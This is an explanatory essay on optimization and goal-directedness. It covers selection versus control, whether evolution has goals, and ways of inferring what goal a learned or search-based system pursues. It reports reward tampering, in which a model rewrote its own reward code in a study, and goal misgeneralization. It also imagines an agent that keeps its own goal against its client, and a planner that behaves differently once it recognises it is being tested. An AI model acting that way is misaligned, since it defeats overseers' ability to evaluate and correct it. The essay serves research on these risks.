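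If keeping a goal intact takes extra resources at every level, agents that care about keeping their goals are at a disadvantage to agents that don't. This would contradict the strong claim that an agent can serve one goal as efficiently as another, but not the usual form of the orthogonality thesis, which is only that a highly intelligent agent with any given goal is possible. The commenter assumed that the disadvantage grows with the logarithm of an agent's complexity, which is slower than in Taylor's compounding example. On that assumption, the commenter thought it quite unlikely to be an unrecoverable problem today, though it would rule out any proof that a safe agent can match an unsafe one at every scale.

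Another reply doubted that well-constructed minds develop sophisticated daemons. The low-level parts of human vision do a great deal of processing and never seem to attempt a takeover. Someone could describe certain mental disorders as daemons, but the commenter considered this pure speculation, and thought it silly to call an optical illusion a daemon.

Vision shows that a powerful system can contain powerful parts that perform only their own functions. But the early visual system handles a narrow kind of input and cannot compare plans, so it meets Arbital's condition that a component be too restricted to contain a daemon. Taylor's alien rocket designers do not meet this condition, because they can reason about anything.

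## Does the search process itself have a goal?

Whether a search process has a goal of its own depends on what kind of optimization it performs and on what it takes to have an objective. People often talk as if searches have goals, saying that evolution wants genes to spread or that training is trying to reduce a network's errors. An agent that has to guard against the programs it breeds might wonder whether the loop that breeds them also has aims.

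### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, complained that people use "optimizer" for two different things. His standard case of *selection* is simulated annealing, a search algorithm that repeatedly tries a candidate and scores it. The algorithm can produce any candidate directly. Earlier tries don't affect how good a candidate is, and bad tries do no harm because only the final choice counts.

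His standard case of *control* is a heat-seeking missile, which repeatedly senses its target and adjusts its course. It flies only one path, and the quality of that path becomes clear when the missile hits or misses. One early wrong turn may put the target out of reach. *Control vs Selection*, a later post by another writer, uses the example of building a house. You use selection if you compare several blueprints and build the one you like most, and control if you start building and change the house as you go.

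Selection is easier to measure than control. Yudkowsky had proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. A search that finds the best of the sixteen four-bit strings has hit a target one-sixteenth the size of its space. For a guided missile, the alternatives are flights that never happened, so somebody has to decide which flights to count and what the missile would have done without guidance. An observer may also have to guess the missile's objective, because a controller need not contain a statement of it.

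Demski's examples range from a bottle cap to a chess program. A bottle cap neither senses nor adjusts anything, while a thermostat does both. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a device with many sensors and many ways of adjusting the temperature might not store the target in any one place. Demski thinks of plants as very complex thermostats of this sort. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, though he guessed that it calculates its course from formulas and doesn't search. A chess program is a controller because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by searching through a great many possible moves.

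Of these, only the chess program clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, which requires an internal search and an explicitly represented objective. Demski thought that things start to resemble agents before they meet it.

### Searches inside controllers, and the reverse

A search inside a controller works on a model of the world, while the controller acts in the world itself. A robot can find the best plan in its model and still fall down stairs that its model doesn't include. Demski therefore compares the distinction between search and control to that between a map and its territory.

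Controllers also occur inside searches. A search that can run only a few tests has to choose each one carefully, because it can't recover the computation a test uses. Organon's agent, which could revise its method between batches of candidates, was controlling a selection process. The more computation each test takes, the more of this skill a search needs. An agent that can't run any tests has to produce a single candidate without checking whether it is good.

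Demski looked for one feature that would separate selection from control, but found exceptions to each candidate. Selection usually gets better feedback, but chess programs search using rough estimates of how good a position is, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. In control, earlier choices usually affect later ones, but in the *multi-armed bandit* problem, a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts, and pulling one lever doesn't change the other machines. Demski still counts this as control because every pull wins or loses real money, and the gambler has to weigh learning more about the machines against playing the one that seems best so far.

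Under the definition he liked best, only the end result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. Natural selection was an exception. He considered it obviously a case of selection, yet every generation has to survive, and the process never returns a final answer. One commenter thought natural selection had most of the features of control, since it can't go back, each generation limits what the next can be, and most possible organisms are out of reach.

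Another forum comment suggests that evolution searches by repeated control, arriving at complicated organisms through a long series of small steps in the real world, whereas people use repeated search to control what they do, comparing several plans before taking each step. When doctors try to wipe out a mutating virus, evolution can look as if it is steering around them, although the mutations arise without regard to their efforts.

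The loop that NASA's engineers ran is a much purer case of selection than evolution in nature. A bad simulated antenna wasted only some computing time, and a design affected the mission only if the team built it. The engineers were the controllers. They had one mission, and when its orbit changed partway through, they ran another search.

Demski ended by saying that he was probably still somewhat confused. He suspected that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system, and that some systems, such as chess programs, need both kinds of analysis.

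### Does an objective have to be written down?

*There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes*, a forum post, argues that evolution doesn't fit Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, though they count it as one. A programmer training a network can point to the line of code that calculates its errors, but nothing in nature contains a rule for calculating fitness. The post also argues that evolution can go round in circles. In side-blotched lizards, for example, the population shifts from one throat colour to the next in a repeating cycle. This is more like a ball floating round a circular river than a ball rolling down a hill, because the lizards aren't approaching any end point.

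A commenter replied that it makes no difference whether the objective is written down, and gave this rule as an example:

new y = y × (1.5 − x × y² / 2)

If you keep applying the rule, y gets closer to 1/√x. With x = 4 and a first guess of 0.3, it gives 0.396, 0.470, 0.497 and 0.49998, approaching 0.5. The rule finds the y that minimises |x − 1/y²|, but that expression doesn't appear in the rule and the computer never calculates it. The program still seems to be an optimizer, even though its author did the algebra in advance.

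The same commenter plausibly guessed that the definition includes the requirement because, without it, everything would count as optimizing something. For any trained network M, we could define an objective that gives 1 to M and 0 to every other network, which would make M the best possible network. The same construction works for a rock or any other object. The commenter's looser requirement is that you should be able to work out the objective fairly easily by inspecting the mechanism, without running the whole process. The rule for y meets this requirement, since a little algebra shows that y stops changing when y² = 1/x. The objective invented for M does not, because nobody could state it before training had produced M.

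Natural selection only partly passes this test. You can predict from inheritance and unequal reproduction that whatever leaves more copies will spread. But you have to study the environment, including the other moths, to tell whether pale moths or dark ones will leave more copies.

The exchange changed the post author's mind, mainly because of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned games such as chess by playing against itself. Its opponent improved along with it, so the best strategy kept changing, as it does for the lizards. Yet any sensible definition of optimization should include its training. The author still saw one difference, which is that a programmer could edit the conditions for checkmate in AlphaZero's code, but nature has no equivalent place to edit.

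For an agent that runs a search, I think the ability to edit matters more than the philosophical question of representation.

NASA's team redirected its search by rewriting one formula. Redirecting natural selection would require changing which organisms survive, for example by altering the climate or introducing a predator.

### Systems that settle

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any state in a large set (the *basin of attraction*) into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. This definition doesn't refer to search or objectives. The system includes both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it acts on.

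One of Flint's examples is a computer finding the square root of two by gradient descent. The program starts with a guess y and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce (y² − 2)². If you overwrite the guess with 5 while the program is running, it still ends up at 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after that sort of interference. Flint says that the first guess can be any number, which isn't quite right. With his step size, a guess of −1 leads to −√2, and guesses above about 22 diverge. But he also points out that there is always a limit to the range of starting points from which a system will reach its target.

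A ball in a valley is an optimizing system by this definition, and so is a tree, which keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch. A satellite isn't, because after a nudge it has no tendency to return to its old orbit. A bottle cap isn't either, because it keeps water in, but water that is already outside has no tendency to go back.

Flint compares optimizing systems in three respects. *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. *Duality* is how clearly you can identify a part of the system that does the optimizing. *Retargetability* is whether a tiny change would give the system a new target. When a robot moves a vase, the robot is clearly the part that optimizes, and changing a few of its memory cells would make it put the vase somewhere else. No such change would make a ball in a valley settle in a different place.

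The two definitions often disagree:

| System | Does it search, with a represented objective? | Does it settle into a few states from many? |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | It searches, but nothing stores the objective | Often, if the environment is stable |
| Genetic algorithm with a fixed score | Yes | Usually, though there may be several places to settle |
| Gradient descent | Yes, if the code calculates the errors | Yes, if the objective is bowl-shaped; otherwise it may settle at one of several low points |
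| Thermostat, heater and room | No, because it doesn't search | Yes |

Fields and Levin describe evolution in terms close to Flint's, as a search through a rugged landscape with several attractors, or places to settle. They apply the same description to a developing embryo, which can reach the same anatomy from different starting points.

Flint's target states are the states a system ends up in, which may not be the ones that score highest. The steepest-ascent climber on four-bit strings usually ends at 0000, the second-best string. Both 0000 and 1111 are targets in Flint's sense. An observer who inferred the climber's objective from where it usually ends would get it wrong.

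Critics worry that the definition is too broad. A metal bar settles to an even temperature from almost any starting pattern of heat, and few people would call it an optimizer. Flint can reply that optimization comes in degrees, as he does when he calls the ball in the valley a weak case. An agent that always wants to travel faster is a harder case for him, because there is no set of states in which it would settle.

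Flint would also reject the question of whether the search process has a goal, because he prefers to ask only about the whole system. A person who is trying to make money needs a working liver, but Flint thinks it makes no sense to ask whether the liver is the part that optimizes income. This approach works well for a tree, but it is less helpful to an agent with an evolutionary subroutine, because the agent can separate the scoring formula from the rest of the loop and needs to know which of them to change.

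### When selection lowers average fitness

Natural selection can lower a population's average fitness, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. This counts against the common argument that evolution has a goal because natural selection maximises fitness.

In this game, two players each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose that individuals inherit one of the two moves, meet partners at random and leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. If x is the share of cooperators, then on average

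cooperator's payoff = 3x

defector's payoff = 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x

Defectors are always ahead, by 1 + x, so the share of cooperators always falls. The mean payoff is

x × 3x + (1 − x)(1 + 4x) = 1 + 3x − x²

which increases with x, from 1 when everyone defects to 3 when everyone cooperates. Selection therefore lowers the mean in every generation. If 99% of the population cooperates at the start, the collapse is slow at first and then very fast:

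| Generation | Share of cooperators | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.99 |
| 5 | 88% | 2.87 |
| 8 | 58% | 2.40 |
| 10 | 25% | 1.70 |
| 12 | 3% | 1.09 |

The Price equation shows why the average payoff can fall under selection, contrary to the usual intuition. If the trait z is the payoff w, the selection term becomes Var(w) / W, which can't be negative, so selection by itself pushes the average up. When half the population cooperates, the mean payoff is 2.25 and this term adds 0.25. But the term for changes between parent and offspring is −0.61, because children of both types meet fewer cooperators than their parents did, so the mean falls to 1.89.

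This population is an optimizing system by Flint's definition. From any mixture that includes some defectors, it moves towards universal defection, and it returns there if you add more cooperators. This target state has the lowest possible mean payoff.

Something similar can happen to plants. A bush that evolves a trunk can shade its neighbours and take their water and nutrients. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and spend energy on wood instead of fruit. The average plant may then leave fewer offspring than the average bush did.

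### Scoring candidates against each other

An agent can avoid this by scoring each candidate independently of the others. NASA's formula gave an antenna the same score whatever else was in the population, apart from the small random errors it included. Mutation can still produce worse designs, but a loop that keeps the best scorers among parents and children discards them. If scoring the same candidate twice always gives the same result, the best and average scores can't get worse, so the search literally climbs its objective function.

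The guarantee disappears when candidates compete directly. In a chess tournament with one point for a win and half for a draw, the average score is always half a point per game, whether the programs are getting better or worse. If program A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A, selection can cycle through the three, as it does with the lizards. A commenter on the post about evolution mentioned a similar failure in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces fakes and another tries to detect them. The first network finds a single output that fools the detector, switches to another when the detector learns to recognize it, and eventually returns to the first.

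AlphaZero shows that competition can also produce very strong play. An agent can check whether competition is improving play by testing each new winner against a fixed set of old opponents.

The prisoner's dilemma needs a different remedy. Suppose an agent breeds programs that share one computer and scores each by how much work it finishes. A program that hoards memory finishes more work but leaves the others able to finish less. If the payoffs are like those in the dilemma, hoarders take over and the total work falls to about a third, even though the agent kept the best scorers in every round. The agent would do better to select among whole groups of programs, scoring each group by its total output. A group of cooperators would then score 3 per program, compared with 1 for a group of hoarders.

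### Is fitness a target or a measure?

Even where average fitness rises, that rise may not be the goal of selection. For example, a breeder who likes pale moths might start with 100 moths, of which 36 are pale, 48 intermediate and 16 dark. One gene controls the colour, and 60% of its copies are the pale version. The breeder breeds all the pale moths, three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. The pale version's share rises to 67.5% in the next generation. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene, each original pale copy leaves 45 descendants on average and each original dark copy leaves 32.5.

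Those last two numbers are the fitnesses of the two versions, and they measure how strongly the breeder favoured paleness. If the breeder had preferred dark moths, the dark version would have had the higher fitness, so it would be strange to say that the breeder was aiming at fitness.

The same arithmetic applies when birds do the selecting. England's peppered moths were mostly pale until factory soot darkened their surroundings and made dark moths harder for birds to see. Dark moths became common in polluted places, and pale ones came back when the air got cleaner. If fitness is only a measure, calling the dark moths fitter, and later the pale ones, meant only that they were leaving more offspring at the time.

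Another commenter on the post about evolution argued that evolution has one target. On this view, reproductive success is like a fixed cost function and the environment is like the training data. Changing the data during training changes what a network learns without changing the function. Both accounts make the same predictions about how the moths evolve, but they describe the products of evolution differently. If the target was reproduction, people who choose to have no children have missed it, but if the targets were particular traits, such as enjoying sex and caring for children, most people still have the aims that evolution selected for.

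The biologist Alan Grafen's formal Darwinism project connects selection with maximisation more carefully. It tries to justify treating an individual organism as if it were an agent maximising something. According to *Efficiency and Responsiveness in Evolution Model*, the project links the equilibria of population genetics to the solutions of optimisation problems. A trait found at equilibrium is optimal in that no other trait would do better there. The project explicitly does not equate this optimality with a quantity that keeps rising as the population evolves.

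The prisoner's dilemma is not a counterexample to Grafen. When everyone defects, each individual is doing as well as it can given what the others do, because switching to cooperation would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. This is true even though universal defection gives the population its lowest average payoff.

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes treating an organism as an agent from treating natural selection as one, as people do when they talk about Mother Nature. He is more sympathetic to treating an organism as an agent, provided that its traits work together towards a common end. A moth's wings, eyes and colouring work together to keep it alive, but a population of moths that turns dark and then pale again is not evidence that natural selection has a plan.

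An evolutionary subroutine calculates a score for each design and then uses the scores to decide which designs to copy, so a bug could make it copy the wrong ones without changing any scores. In nature, no score is calculated before the copying, and fitness is a count of the copies. Calling a subroutine's objective function "the search's goal" is therefore reasonable shorthand, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the loop cares about the function. Unlike the memory planner, a blind loop makes no predictions that could lead it to resist a change to its objective function. If the agent replaces the scoring formula, the loop selects by the new one from the next generation.

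## How can we tell what goal a learned or search-based system has?

A blind evolutionary loop selects candidates using the scoring formula it contains. The agent that runs the loop can change that formula, and whether it does is evidence about the agent's own goal.

Suppose an AI agent manages money for a client (its *principal*, the person it acts for). It evolves trading programs, scores each by the profit it would have made on past prices, and trades with the highest scorer. Then it learns that the client wants low risk. If the agent rewrites the scoring function to penalise risk, the profit goal belonged to the subroutine, which the agent was using to serve the client. If the agent understands what the client wants but keeps selecting programs for profit, the profit goal was the agent's own.

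Before the news, both kinds of agent would have run the same loop and made the same trades, so the client couldn't have told them apart from their trading records. Their responses to the news can also mislead. An agent may leave the function unchanged because it didn't understand what the news implied or can't edit the code. It may rewrite the function only because it expects the client to dismiss it otherwise. Gershman's goal-choosing agent, which loses interest in goals it has mastered, might coincidentally drop profit in the same week. The client could check for such a coincidence by running a copy of the agent that isn't given the news.

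Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed four accounts of what it is to have a goal. They are based on how well the goal predicts behaviour, what past selection favoured, what the system represents internally, and how it responds when its circumstances change.

### Prediction and history

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting a thing's behaviour from its supposed beliefs and desires the *intentional stance*. As MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, he held that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. Before the news, "it wants profit" and "it wants to serve the client" predict the agent's trades equally well. The agent's reaction to the news makes one of them the better predictor.

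Suppose the winning evolved program is a short rule: hold a share when its average price over the last 10 days is above its average over the last 50, and otherwise sell. Assuming its goal is profit predicts some of the trades, but anyone who has read the rule can predict all of them, including those that lose money, so the goal adds nothing. If the winner were a million lines of tangled code, assuming a goal might be the only practical way to predict its trades. Whether a program has a goal then seems to depend partly on how much the observer knows, which is awkward if you want to know something about the program itself.

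The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead define a thing's function by its history. On their *selected effects* accounts, a heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped earlier hearts get copied. By the same reasoning, the trading rule's function is to make a profit, whatever the client wants. It keeps that function after the market changes and it starts to lose money, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping.

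The agent's function depends on the process that selected it, even if the agent itself selects for something else. If its developers trained it to satisfy clients, that is its function, and it would be malfunctioning if it ignored the news and kept breeding for profit. This description is sensible, but it would have led the client to expect the wrong behaviour.

The history of selection can also leave the function unclear. A frog snaps at flies and at any other small, dark thing that moves past. Almost all such things in its ancestors' ponds were food, so selection favoured detecting food and also detecting small, dark, moving things. Millikan takes the frog's signal to be about food, while Neander takes it to be about small, dark, moving things. In the trading case, if the fastest-rising shares were also the most profitable throughout the test data, selection for profit was equally selection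 for buying whatever rises fastest.

### Looking inside, and changing the world

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish a system's purpose, which is what it is optimized for, from its goal, which is what it optimizes. Selection optimized the trading rule for profit, but the rule doesn't optimize anything. A program that simulated possible trades and chose the one with the highest predicted profit would have a goal in their sense, because it would use an internal objective to choose.

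On this account, we find the agent's goal by looking at what the agent consults when it decides whether to keep the scoring function. A programmer may be able to find this in ordinary code, but it is much harder to find in a neural network. In one Sokoban network, for example, researchers found the network's plans but not a rule that scores them. An inspector also has to show that a stored objective affects what the program does, because a program might contain a formula for profit that no other part of the code uses.

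The remaining account uses experiments to test for goals. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe got wider.

They illustrate the method with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

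0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

while choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start choosing left. It will also switch if the experimenter changes the ice so that it usually slips.

The experimenter cuts the links between these things to find out which the mouse wants as an end in itself. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.

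The same experiment works on the trading agent. Suppose the client arranges to receive a fixed income whatever the trades earn, makes sure the agent knows this, and then changes which trades are profitable. If the agent wanted profit only for the client's sake, it would have no reason to breed new programs to find the newly profitable trades. So if it keeps adjusting its search to find profit, it wants profit for its own sake. The news about risk is a milder version of this experiment because it weakens the link between profit and the client's satisfaction without breaking it.

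The evolved rule fails the test because it keeps trading the same way even if the market changes so that it loses money. Similarly, a thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires its heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. By the same reasoning, the trading rule together with the loop that bred it would count as an agent, because the loop would have produced a different rule for a different market. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

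The method's result depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model of the trading agent leaves out the client's satisfaction, the method will label profit as a final goal even if it is only a means. The result also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the system. In a common training set-up called actor-critic, the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest estimate. The critic's objective is accuracy, and the actor's is to follow the critic. Neither has high reward as its own objective, but together they steer towards it, and Kenton and colleagues accept a description of the pair as one agent that seeks high reward. An agent and its evolutionary loop can also be described either as separate parts with their own objectives or as one agent. The method has trouble with agents that share a goal because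 it merges them into one, so it could not separate the trading agent from its client if their goals were identical.

### Why the training objective does not settle the matter

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues against inferring a system's goal from the objective its developers used in training. He was writing about reinforcement learning, in which a program calculates a number called the reward and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Turner thinks reward is better understood as what shapes the system than as what the trained system is trying to maximise, though textbooks often describe it the second way.

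In one of his examples, a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself and trigger more strengthening. But unless training has already strengthened thoughts about reward, it has no obvious motive to do so. A robot that cares about tidying also has a reason not to press the button, because doing so might make it care about the button instead and stop tidying.

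Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The definition concerns the agent's choices, so it applies even if the agent doesn't explicitly represent reward.

You can't infer a system's goal from the rule that selected it. Turner answers the objection that training selects agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward, such as rubbish ending up in the bin. He also cites evolution, whose products mostly don't aim at reproductive success. To show that reward-seeking is unlikely in any particular case, Turner also needs his account of how training works.

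In 2023 he added that the essay was about *model-free policy-gradient* methods, which adjust behaviour directly without learning to predict the environment. Critics doubt the claim even there, because such a method can train a network that does its own learning. An answer in the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives an example with two slot machines, of which only the left one pays well at first. A simple network with no inputs learns to choose the left machine, and if the experimenter then stops training and swaps the payouts, it keeps choosing left. A recurrent network, which has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, loses perhaps five times after the swap and then changes machines, even though its weights are frozen.

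Five failures can be a sensible threshold. Suppose the good machine pays three times in four and the bad one pays once in four. Each failure then triples the odds that someone has swapped them. If those odds start at 1 to 200, they reach 81 to 200 after four failures and 243 to 200 after five, when a swap becomes more likely than not.

By Kenton and colleagues' test, the frozen recurrent network is an agent and the frozen simple network isn't. But the example doesn't show that the recurrent network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The task is to choose the machine that pays, so the network can't do the task without getting the reward, or get the reward without doing the task. Another contributor, who has studied dopamine, thinks people optimize for reward, but badly, and that smarter agents will do it better. The contributor concedes that people make fatal sacrifices for others and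 usually say they would refuse a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life.

Turner has since said that he finds reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. The evidence so far is limited. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), researchers at Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes, then gave it access to the code for its own reward. It rewrote the code in fewer than 1% of trials. It is worrying that the model did this at all, but such a low rate is far from a reliable preference.

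Part of the dispute is about the word "goal". *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the target states that an agent acts to bring about from the success metrics by which it learns. Once training has stopped, only the target states guide what the agent does. The two are harder to separate in people, who keep learning while they act. The trading rule's success metric was profit, but the rule has no target state.

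### One training record, two goals

Hubinger and colleagues' red-door example, in which an agent could learn to seek either doors or red things, was hypothetical. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) produced real cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

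They called this *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent keeps its abilities in new surroundings but pursues the wrong goal. An agent that was simply incompetent would have fallen into a pit. As in the maze with red doors, the objective function wasn't at fault. "Get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, so more levels of the same kind could not have separated them. Putting the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common, because an agent that only ran right lost reward in those levels.

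Later work on another of their agents suggests that saying an agent learned "the wrong goal" can be too simple. That agent had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that it pursued several goals depending on the context. They also found eleven parts of the network that tracked where the cheese was, and could partly control where the agent went by altering them. So the network represented the cheese's location and used that information, even though the agent sometimes headed for the corner instead.

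The same ambiguity affects predictions about language models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares the hypotheses that powerful AI systems will pursue reward, follow a mixture of context-dependent habits, or pursue an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Supporters of each hypothesis can point out that an AI with that motivation would do well in training. Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the model, uses "motivation" for a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some outcome. Redwood uses this definition to predict behaviour and doesn't claim that anything shaped like a motivation exists inside the system, so its account is close to Dennett's.

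When several hypotheses about a system's goal fit the same behaviour, people have to choose between them on other grounds, such as simplicity. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is a natural guess because it is a simple goal that needs no roundabout reasoning, but that the same is true of several related goals. The choice matters in practice because, as the follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns, AI systems that behave almost identically in training may act radically differently afterwards. The follow-up adds that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's motivations might change when it reflects on them, which no record of training behaviour would reveal.

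### Putting numbers on goal-directedness

The simplest formal definition of a system's goal is its *behavioural objective*, the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from behaviour to the reward that would explain it. Hubinger and colleagues note that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap, but knowing this is useless. A measure of a system's goal therefore has to penalise or rule out goals that just restate the behaviour.

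Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, do this by comparing two explanations. Either the system is an agent that pursues some goal, with occasional random mistakes, or it is a device that maps inputs to outputs by some rule. Bayes' theorem gives

odds that it is an agent = prior odds × P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)

To see how this works, suppose an observer sees a robot in ten places, with four possible moves in each, and every move lies on the only shortest route to the same landmark. If all device rules are equally likely, the chance of these ten moves is 1 in 4^10, or about one in a million. If the robot is an agent heading for one of 20 landmarks, the chance is 1 in 20. The observations favour an agent by about 52,000 to 1. (Orseau and colleagues give simpler goals more weight, but the principle is the same.)

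Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this method. First, in very simple settings, a description of the system's goal is no shorter than a description of its rule. If a system makes a single choice between left and right, "it wants to go left" explains nothing that "it goes left" doesn't. Second, the method considers only what the system actually does, so it might classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

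MacDermott and colleagues' measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* or MEG, asks how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does. It takes a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and assumes that the system chooses each action with probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of the action)

When β is 0, the choice is random, and as β grows, the system picks the best action more and more reliably. With k actions to choose from, the prediction scores

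average of [log P(action taken) − log(1 / k)]

and MEG is the highest score that any value of β gives. For a series of choices, the method also takes account of later ones and adds up the scores.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right and walks towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and its average log probability is −0.50. Random guessing has an average of −0.69, so the mouse's MEG for getting cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely the result is to be an accident.

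If the utility function is unknown, the method tries many and keeps the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. The observer must choose which outcomes the utility function may depend on. The system's own actions are left out, because otherwise any system with completely predictable behaviour would get the maximum score. For this reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text would not be very informative.

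They tested the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent must reach a target without being blown off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, its MEG fell towards zero, as it should. They then enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, always using the best policy for the current target. MEG for the true reward fell, because an easier goal is more likely to be reached by accident. But MEG stayed high when they used the best-fitting utility function instead. The best policy headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal of reaching only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the true reward did.

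The trading agent illustrates a limit of MEG that MacDermott and colleagues prove. If an agent's choices affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, its MEG for the intermediate outcome is at least as high as for the final one. Suppose that, before the news, the trades affected the client's satisfaction only through profit. The agent's MEG for profit would then be at least as high as for the client's satisfaction, even if the agent cared only about the client.

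Two rival goals can also have the same MEG score. Suppose a program chooses the more profitable of two trades on 90% of days, with the same gap in profit each time. Its MEG for profit is about 0.37 per day. If the more profitable trade is always in the faster-rising share, its MEG for buying faster-rising shares is also about 0.37. The scores can differ only if the data include days when the two goals favour different trades. MEG can also change a lot when the system's surroundings change, because it measures behaviour only in the situations the system meets.

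### Testing language-model agents

Researchers have mostly tested language-model agents by giving them a goal and measuring how well they stick to it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures how fully models use their abilities. The researchers split each task, such as building a tower from blocks, into parts, measured each model's ability on the parts, and calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully. For example, if random moves would score 2, full use of the model's abilities would score 10, and the model scores 6, it has achieved half of its possible improvement over random moves.

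Most of the models tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not make full use of their abilities, and prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities separates a lack of effort from a lack of skill, which a plain test score cannot do. But a model that falls short may have given up or may be pursuing something else, and this measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

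*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation close to the trading case. Agents in a simulated stock-trading job received a goal in their instructions, then came under pressure to pursue competing goals. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, though all the models drifted to some extent. The method is of more lasting interest than the scores, because these models are now far behind the best ones.

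A good agent resists pressure to change its goal in the goal-drift test, but changes its scoring function in the trading test when the client's wishes turn out to be different. An agent that adopted whatever goal it heard most recently would pass the trading test and fail the goal-drift test, while one that never changed anything would do the reverse. Neither test alone is enough to identify an agent that serves its client, but an agent that passes both is a much better candidate.

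### Where the accounts disagree

The four accounts lead to different answers even for simple programs. Three examples are the moving-average rule discussed earlier, an identical rule that a corrupted file happened to produce, and a hypothetical program that plans ahead to make as many trades as possible. This last program won the agent's tournament because trading was cheap in the test data and frequent trading made money.

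| Account | Rule bred for profit | Identical rule produced by accident | Planner that maximises trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive usefulness | No goal needed | No goal needed | Many trades |
| Selected effects | Profit | None | Profit |
| Internal representation | None | None | Many trades |
| Response to intervention | None for the rule alone | None | Many trades |

The two identical rules will always make the same trades, so knowing their different origins doesn't help anyone predict a trade. Their origins matter if the client asks whether the program is broken, because only the rule bred for profit has a function, and it fails at that function when it loses money.

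The disagreement could be expensive in the planner's case. If the broker raises its fees, a client who relied on the program's history would expect it to trade less, but the program will look for new ways to keep the number of trades up. An experimenter could discover this in advance by raising the fees in a simulation, and an inspector might find the count of trades in the program's code, but only if they thought to look. A test that varied only the prices could make the planner appear to seek profit, and a planner able to recognise the simulation might trade less until the test was over.
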